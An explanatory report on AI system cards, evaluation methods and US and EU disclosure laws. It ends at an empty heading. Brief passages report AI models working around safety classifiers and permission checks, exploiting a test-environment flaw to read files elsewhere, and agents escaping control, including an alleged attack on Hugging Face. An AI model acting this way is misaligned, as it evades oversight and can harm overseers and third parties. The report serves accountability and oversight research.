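# Transparency reports and access to evaluations for deployed AI models: what to disclose and which measures reveal the most

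## Transparency reports, evaluation suites and the people who use them

A transparency report is a developer's public account of how it built, tested and released an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and sometimes of how people have used the model since. Most such reports are model cards, which describe a single model, or system cards, which also cover the filters, instructions and access rules that stand between the model and its users. The largest developers now publish one with nearly every major release. They began doing so voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now require some of this disclosure. Readers use these reports to judge things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it treats different groups of people fairly. Most of the evidence they find is test scores, so their conclusions depend heavily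 on how the tests produce those scores.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is a fairly typical recent example and runs to more than 200 pages. There are newer cards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from November, but the form changes slowly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents as they appear, found "no meaningful differences" between the training section of Anthropic's next card and those of its predecessors.

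The section on training data takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It names its web crawler, states that the crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may copy, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It does not name any datasets or give quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on training data, which describes the data as diverse and filtered, in part to reduce personal information.

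Fable and Mythos have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic also saved "snapshots" of the model at several points in training and kept a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Unless otherwise noted in the card, its results come from the final snapshots.

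Test results fill roughly 190 pages and cover seven areas, including weapons-related knowledge, hacking, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and ordinary skills such as coding. These chapters also describe the safeguards, which include classifiers (separate programs that block risky exchanges about biology or computer security). Anthropic concedes that the security classifiers will still block some harmless requests.

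Cards contain the least information about use after release, because they are published on release day. Anthropic does report on its staff's use of the model before release. Monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Some developers update their cards later. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a change log, which by the end of September listed corrected scores, rewritten passages and two new appendices. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring after launch and on action against users' accounts.

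The parts of a report are less predictable outside the largest companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned any safety evaluation. A reader comparing two models may therefore first have to work out which headings correspond.

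### From datasheets to risk reports

Transparency reports for AI began with documentation for datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset record how they built it and what they meant it for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which did the same for trained models, and Matthew Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service makes declarations about the whole service.

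*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that datasheets, FactSheets and model cards don't quite suit general-purpose models. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a FactSheet describes a service that may combine several models. Model cards come closest, but their original template dates from a time when a typical model did one job and a few error rates described it. The template has no dedicated place for safety tests and does not require the developer to tie each claimed ability to a particular test, prompt and scoring rule.

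System cards address a different problem, which is that much of what a user encounters lies outside the model. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in 2023. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but Mythos may answer a virology question that is blocked in Fable, so a description of the weights alone would mislead users of either. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula, a Norwegian research centre that has reviewed several system cards for transparency, defines them broadly as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Usage of the term is loose, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to system cards and a "model card" for an image classifier side by side.

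Some of the argument about danger has recently moved from system cards into separate documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered the risk that a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, might act against its developer's intentions. The company's August 2026 risk report covered all its models. Anthropic explains that a system card accompanies each release and describes what the new model changes, while a risk report sets out how capabilities, threats and protections fit together across the company. Someone who reads only the card can miss the reasoning about overall risk. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to the August report for its reasons.

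### How a test question becomes a score

An evaluation suite consists of test questions, prompts, the code that runs the tests, scoring rules and stored results. Suppose a developer wants to know whether hospital staff could safely rely on its model, and writes 500 questions about drug doses. One of them is: "A vial holds 250 mg of a drug in 5 mL of liquid. The prescription is for 400 mg. How many millilitres should the nurse draw up?" The answer is 400 ÷ 250 × 5, or 8 mL.

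In an evaluation, the model receives each question in a prompt that may also include an instruction to reply with only a number and a unit, several worked examples, or an invitation to reason step by step. Dhar and colleagues point out that these choices can change scores significantly, and they recommend that developers publish the prompt setup and the metric beside every score. Their sample card for OLMo 2, an openly released model, reports 85.1 on a test of school mathematics, with eight worked examples, written-out reasoning and exact matching of answers, so another researcher could try to repeat the test. For a small model in Alibaba's Qwen series, they listed eleven capability tests but could fill in the metric for only five.

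The harness is the code that delivers the prompt and collects the reply. Its settings determine how long the model may think, whether it has a calculator, and what happens if the connection fails. If the length limit cuts the model off halfway through its working, the harness may record a wrong answer from a model that could do the sum. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test to support newer models' thinking settings, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps this small, but the old scores were therefore a poor basis for ranking the two models. OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

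Next a grader, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, decides whether the reply is right. A rule that accepts only the exact text "8 mL" will reject "8.0 ml". A more lenient model grader will accept "8.0 ml", and might also accept "about 8 mL", which a pharmacist might not. If the strict rule rejects 20 correct replies out of 500, the score falls by four percentage points with no change in the model.

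Finally, the developer combines the marks into one score. Suppose the grader accepts 430 of the 500 replies, or 86%. If the questions are a random sample of all the dose questions one might ask, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about three points either way. A rival model at 84% may be no worse. The rule for repeated tries matters even more. Suppose the model gets the vial question right 70% of the time and its tries are independent. It will pass 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴) if the developer allows four tries and counts any success, but only 24% of the time (0.7⁴) if all four replies must be correct. OpenAI applies the stricter rule in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. With a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if all *n* fail.

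The 86% is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a developer reports in place of a property nobody can observe directly. The property here is whether patients will come to harm when nurses rely on the model. Dose arithmetic has some bearing on that, but the questions include no illegible prescriptions or tired nurses who type 40 instead of 400, so a model that does well on the test could still do badly on the ward. Developers sometimes admit to such gaps. One test in Anthropic's card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically. The grader can pass designs that would not yield a working virus and reject approaches that might be valid.

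Contamination is a different fault, in which test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. If a nursing forum had posted the vial problem with its solution, and the developer's crawler had copied the page, the model might produce "8 mL" from memory. The score would then no longer measure even dose arithmetic, let alone safety on the ward. One crude check is to change the prescription to 300 mg, which makes the correct answer 6 mL. A model that remembers the forum may still answer 8 mL.

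### Who reads the results

Four groups receive different information about a model. The public gets the cards and whatever else a developer posts, sometimes with parts removed. Anthropic's card, for example, links to a redacted copy of the August risk report. Regulators can ask for more where the law lets them. Business customers can ask for more by contract, and they have practical reasons to. Mamirov and colleagues note that hospitals, schools and public agencies often cannot see how a developer tested a model or what changed between versions. Evaluators contracted by a developer may test versions that nobody else outside the company can use. Anthropic gives some of them the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both, and uses their results in deciding whether to launch. The public often depends on the developer to report what these evaluators found. For example, Anthropic's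 card reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, think a developer should start from these readers rather than from the information it happens to have. They borrow the idea of materiality from corporate sustainability reporting, where both worked for decades. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by the report's main users, so what is material depends on the reader. Investors decide where to put capital and need to know about financial risks. Governments decide on policy and enforcement and need to know about effects on society. Civil society groups need to know about effects on people, and AI researchers need information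 that bears on safety and security. In their view, benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who would learn more from a plain account of where the risks are concentrated and who on the board is responsible for them. They also want reports to follow a regular schedule and use uniform methods from year to year.

Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose draft disclosure recommendations they promote in the article, and the nonprofit is also a client of Allison-Hope's. They base their case on experience in another field and cite no study of how people use AI reports. Their case still explains fairly well why a 200-page card can leave many readers unsatisfied. It seems weaker as a guide to what a company may leave out, because legislators and investors often rely on specialists to read the tables for them, and a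 company that chooses its audience also has some say over what counts as material.

Uniform methods are also harder to achieve here than in accounting. Tests become too easy for new models within months, and OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with current ones because the graders, datasets and policies have changed. To partly address this, it publishes new scores for some earlier models beside those of the new one, much as a company restates last year's accounts under a new rule.

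### Access to the tests and access to the model

Calls for "access" to AI evaluations can mean access to the tests or access to the model. Access to the tests means seeing the questions, prompts, harness, grader and stored results. Access to the model means being able to run it through an ordinary subscription, in a version without safeguards, or by holding the weights. Some contracted evaluators get much more, including employee-like access to a company's staff and records, an arrangement called embedded assessment.

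A pharmacist who had the 500 dose questions and the stored replies, but no access to the model, could find badly worded questions, notice that the grader had rejected "8.0 ml", and search the web for copies of the vial problem. The pharmacist could not confirm that the model gave those replies. A researcher who had access to the model but not the questions could write a new dose test and might find that the model scored 70%, but could not tell whether the developer's 86% came from easier questions, a more lenient grader or contamination.

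Even someone with the questions and a subscription may be unable to repeat a published result, because the developer tested a different version or setup of the model. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the system-level safeguards used in its products. Several of the biology scores in Anthropic's September card come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, since the finished model refuses too many of the questions. "Trusted access" programs do not solve this problem by themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Those accepted can use the model in their own work, but they do not get any of Anthropic's tests.

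The two kinds of access also have different risks. Publishing the dose questions would let them leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. Releasing a model without safeguards could help someone do harm with it. A developer may thus have a good reason to refuse only one of them. Some tests also aren't the developer's to share. The virology test on which the two Claude models changed places came from two outside organizations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

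## What developers must publish and what they do publish

California has legally required parts of the system card since January 1, 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first safety law for "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, and as milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's rules took effect in August 2025. All of these leave developers much freedom over what to say. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what 13 companies disclosed before most of the laws applied.

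### California's SB 53

*SB 53*, reprinted in full by GovBuddy (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items would fit on one page and include no test results.

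Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. The summary of third-party involvement needs little detail. A developer could comply by writing that two outside organizations tested the model for two weeks, without naming them or describing their findings separately from its own.

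The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that gives nurses wrong drug doses would not meet this definition even if it killed many patients one at a time, so its developer would not have to publish its score on a test of dose arithmetic. SB 53 does not require fairness results or coding scores either, and much of a 200-page system card is therefore still voluntary. It also does not require any account of the training data, which a separate California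 law covers.

Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. It has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. In the first public dispute, reported in *Fortune* in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly SB 53, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.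 OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Other documents go only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymized and aggregated information.

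The confidential summaries matter because developers have to publish only once they make a model available to others. A company could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report about it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They found little guidance on what developers should disclose about this use and propose four categories of information: the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards, and who makes the decisions. They intend the list for both public system cards and confidential reports to regulators.

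Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers should be able to tell that something is missing and roughly why. But nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, and a trade secret claim is hard to judge without seeing what was redacted.

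The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would break the law but face no fine under that clause. Perhaps the most useful provision is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban also covers voluntary claims, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

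### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is final but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, so the duties could become more specific than California's. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, summarizes the duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed documents on risk management and reporting safety incidents, with the heaviest duties falling on large developers.

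The final RAISE Act is closer to California's SB 53 than the original bill was. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, lawmakers replaced the computing-power threshold for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill had also required independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of that requirement to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

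Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement follows on January 1, 2028. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will then have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which no other state requires.

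The NYU Stern center says the audits will test whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every major release for knowledge of biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. An auditor could discover that staff had skipped the test for one release, or that a model had scored 85% and been released without the safeguards. The company could still pass if the 80% threshold was too high, or if the test was too easy to reveal much about the model's knowledge of weapons. An audit still improves on a system card that nobody outside the company has checked, because outsiders cannot see missed tests or broken promises for themselves.

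These laws could still face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. New York still finished its law after the order, and Illinois passed one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

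### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document more than California does, but they don't have to publish most of it. Its rules cover "general-purpose AI models", a broader category than California's frontier models. Developers must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Companies that build products on the model, such as a dosing assistant for hospitals, are entitled to information about its capabilities and limitations. Regulators can request technical documentation that includes how the developer trained and tested the model.

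Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, written by 13 independent experts, explains how developers can comply. Under the Code, developers also send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model, but they publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

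Wan and colleagues likewise conclude that the Act requires little disclosure to the public. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the technical documentation. Signing it is optional, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Of the 13 companies in the Index, seven had signed in full by late 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer), xAI had signed in part, and five had not.

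| Law | In force from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

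EU officials may therefore learn much about how a developer tested its model, while the public learns only what the developer chooses to put in its system card. California's shorter list of requirements may be more useful to people outside government, because large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the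 state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say.

The Carnegie report presents the law as a first step and argues that California still needs to strengthen the field of outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It also leaves several questions to the early stages of implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the answers. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.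 These moves don't discredit the analysis, but they suggest that the pool of experts is small.

One objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can review incident reports, employees who deal with these risks are protected if they report violations, and the attorney general can sue. But the statute does not authorize any agency to rerun a developer's tests, inspect its stored results or examine an unreleased model. The Illinois audits will partly fill this gap starting in 2028.

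California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much developers can keep out of public view. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The suit, filed on November 16, centers on a July attack by about 700 agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and accuses the company of violating California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its response has been "extensive and transparent" and has included detailed technical and independent reports. A spokesperson also said that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every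 major lab has identified.

The court has not yet tested these allegations. Even if they are accurate, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the incidents. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's attempts to deceive its developer count only if they materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke them. Agents could escape from a test environment many times without meeting either standard. The Carnegie report's concern about incident reporting therefore seems well founded, and a broader definition of a critical safety incident would probably address it better than higher fines would.

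xAI has sued to block California's training-data law, arguing that it violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Sokhansanj, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks companies could raise similar arguments against future transparency laws. The trade-secret argument looks weak against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets and requires only summaries. It would be stronger against a law that required developers to hand over whole evaluation suites.

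### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run the Index since 2023. The latest edition appeared in December 2025, and there was no 2026 edition by early December 2026. The latest scores are for the models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and they mostly predate the laws above.

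Each company can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four are "upstream" and cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover how people use the model and how the company responds to problems. For instance, a company earns one point for publishing its thresholds for unacceptable risk and another for disclosing how often it enforces its rules for users.

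Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports addressing every indicator, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

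The average final score was 40.69. Companies earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. They disclosed least about training data and computing power, and little about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

| Company | Score | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Company |
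| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Index team |

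The companies that sell mainly to businesses scored an average of 68, compared with about 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. Consumers are less likely to ask where a chatbot's training data came from.

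This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, while six of the other nine did not, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as the rest. A company can disclose things in its own report that researchers would never find in public documents. The business-focused companies still score higher when compared only with others that wrote their own reports, since Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged only 36. But Amazon's 39 is close to that, so the gap depends on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The business-focused average might also have been lower if it had included one company that declined to take part, saying this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

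A better-supported conclusion is that companies have a lot of choice in what they disclose. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about anything else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs, as IBM did, but scored 32 or less. Some of the reasons companies give for not disclosing information deserve consideration. Google, for example, told the researchers that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. IBM and Writer did publish such figures, but their models are much smaller than Google's, so publishing them probably revealed less.

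### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is misleading

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication, states that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". Some of that decline is real, but the averages exaggerate it.

Much of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, and no longer included five of the 14 companies scored in 2024. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from about 55 to about 49. Some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

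Even the six-point fall compares scores from two different tests, because the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company could have published the same information in both years and lost the point. The source of the information also changed, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

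The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped making particular disclosures. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped reporting the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Together, these changes suggest that many leading companies did become less open, but they do not show by how much.

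### What a count of disclosures leaves out

Even with perfectly consistent indicators, a comparison would measure only how many things a company discloses, because every indicator is worth one point however much a reader can learn from it. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use. None earned the point for reporting how much their test questions overlap with their training data, although that figure could change how a reader interprets every capability score in a system card.

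Developers can now generally earn a point on the Index without disclosing the information if they don't have it and name the party that does, or if a contract prevents disclosure and they make that obligation clear. This is fair to companies that rent their computers from a cloud provider and can't measure the electricity. It may also inflate the scores of companies that sell to businesses. Writer earned all of the points for usage data and IBM earned 80%, yet Wan and colleagues note that both reported lacking information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what.

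A point also doesn't depend on whether the results are good. IBM's report gives its model's safety scores for seven kinds of harm, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.3. This rule makes sense for a transparency index, because companies would otherwise have a reason to hide bad results, but it means that IBM's index score of 95 is not evidence that its model is safer than one from a company that scored 35.

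A company's score also depends on who wrote the checklist. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models that the German public sector might use, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation the EU AI Act requires. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, well above the Index's 41%. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and two of Meta's small Llama models tied for third place with 31 points, or 74%, although both companies did poorly in the Index. The results are compatible because the projects examined different models and used different questions, but a company that wanted to look transparent could truthfully cite whichever score was higher.

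Legal checklists have the same weakness. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documents in response to California's training-data law, but that some contained little beyond general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." A regulator who only counted documents would have recorded three disclosures. SB 53 allows similarly minimal compliance because it sets no standard for how detailed a summary must be. A large developer could report that it had assessed its model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable. An official with a checklist might well mark the requirement as met, but a biologist would still not know which questions the model had answered, how well it had done, or what score would have worried the company.

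## How to tell how much a disclosed measure reveals

A measure reveals something about a model's safety only if safe and unsafe models tend to get different results on it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reported result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model is unsafe, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, which is stronger the closer the ratio is to zero.

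### The likelihood ratio in an invented example

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are unsafe in a particular way, such as giving dangerous medical advice when a user insists. A reader who knows nothing else about a model should put the chance that it is unsafe at 20%. Its developer then reports that it passed a public benchmark, which 80% of unsafe models and 95% of safe models pass. Of the 1,000 models, 160 unsafe ones and 760 safe ones would pass, so the chance that this one is unsafe falls only from 20% to 160 ÷ 920, or about 17%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which is close enough to 1 that the reader learns very little from the result.

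Suppose instead that the developer reports a pass on a hidden test, whose questions it has never seen, and that 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe models pass. Then 40 unsafe models and 720 safe ones would pass, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 40 ÷ 760, or about 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.22. The hidden test wrongly fails twice as many safe models as the public benchmark does, but it is much more useful because so few unsafe models pass.

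Readers with other starting points can multiply their own odds by the same ratio. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 46% after the public benchmark and 18% after the hidden test. Ratios from separate tests can also be multiplied together if the results are independent once we know whether the model is safe. Nine independent public benchmarks would provide about as much evidence as the one hidden test. If the nine benchmarks all measure much the same thing, nine passes may provide little more evidence than one.

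A failure on the public benchmark would be far more informative than a pass, but developers have more reason to publish passes. Only 40 unsafe models and 40 safe ones fail it, so a failure would raise the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 50%.

### Five tests of a measure

In practice nobody has a large collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe, so nobody can look up these percentages. Readers can, however, ask five questions about a measure that affect how far its likelihood ratio is from 1:

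1. Does it track the property the reader cares about?
2. Does it separate models that differ in that property?
3. How costly would it be to fake a good result?
4. Could the developer have selected which results to publish?
5. Can outsiders check the result?

Tracking and separation would matter even if every developer were perfectly honest. Faking, selection and checking matter because developers gain from good results.

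### Whether a score tracks the property

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The term is also used in psychology, which has long tested for things that can't be observed, such as personality. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined 445 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models.

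About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, can mean many things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

The choice of questions can undermine validity even when the definition is clear. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The invented dose question about the vial has the same weakness, because its answer is exactly 8 mL and many real doses are not whole numbers.

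A measure's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable with using it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A developer could therefore report an accurate score but draw a conclusion that it doesn't support.

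Some of these percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are common in system cards. Company benchmarks could be better or worse than the academic ones, but readers usually have less information for judging them.

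### Whether a score separates models

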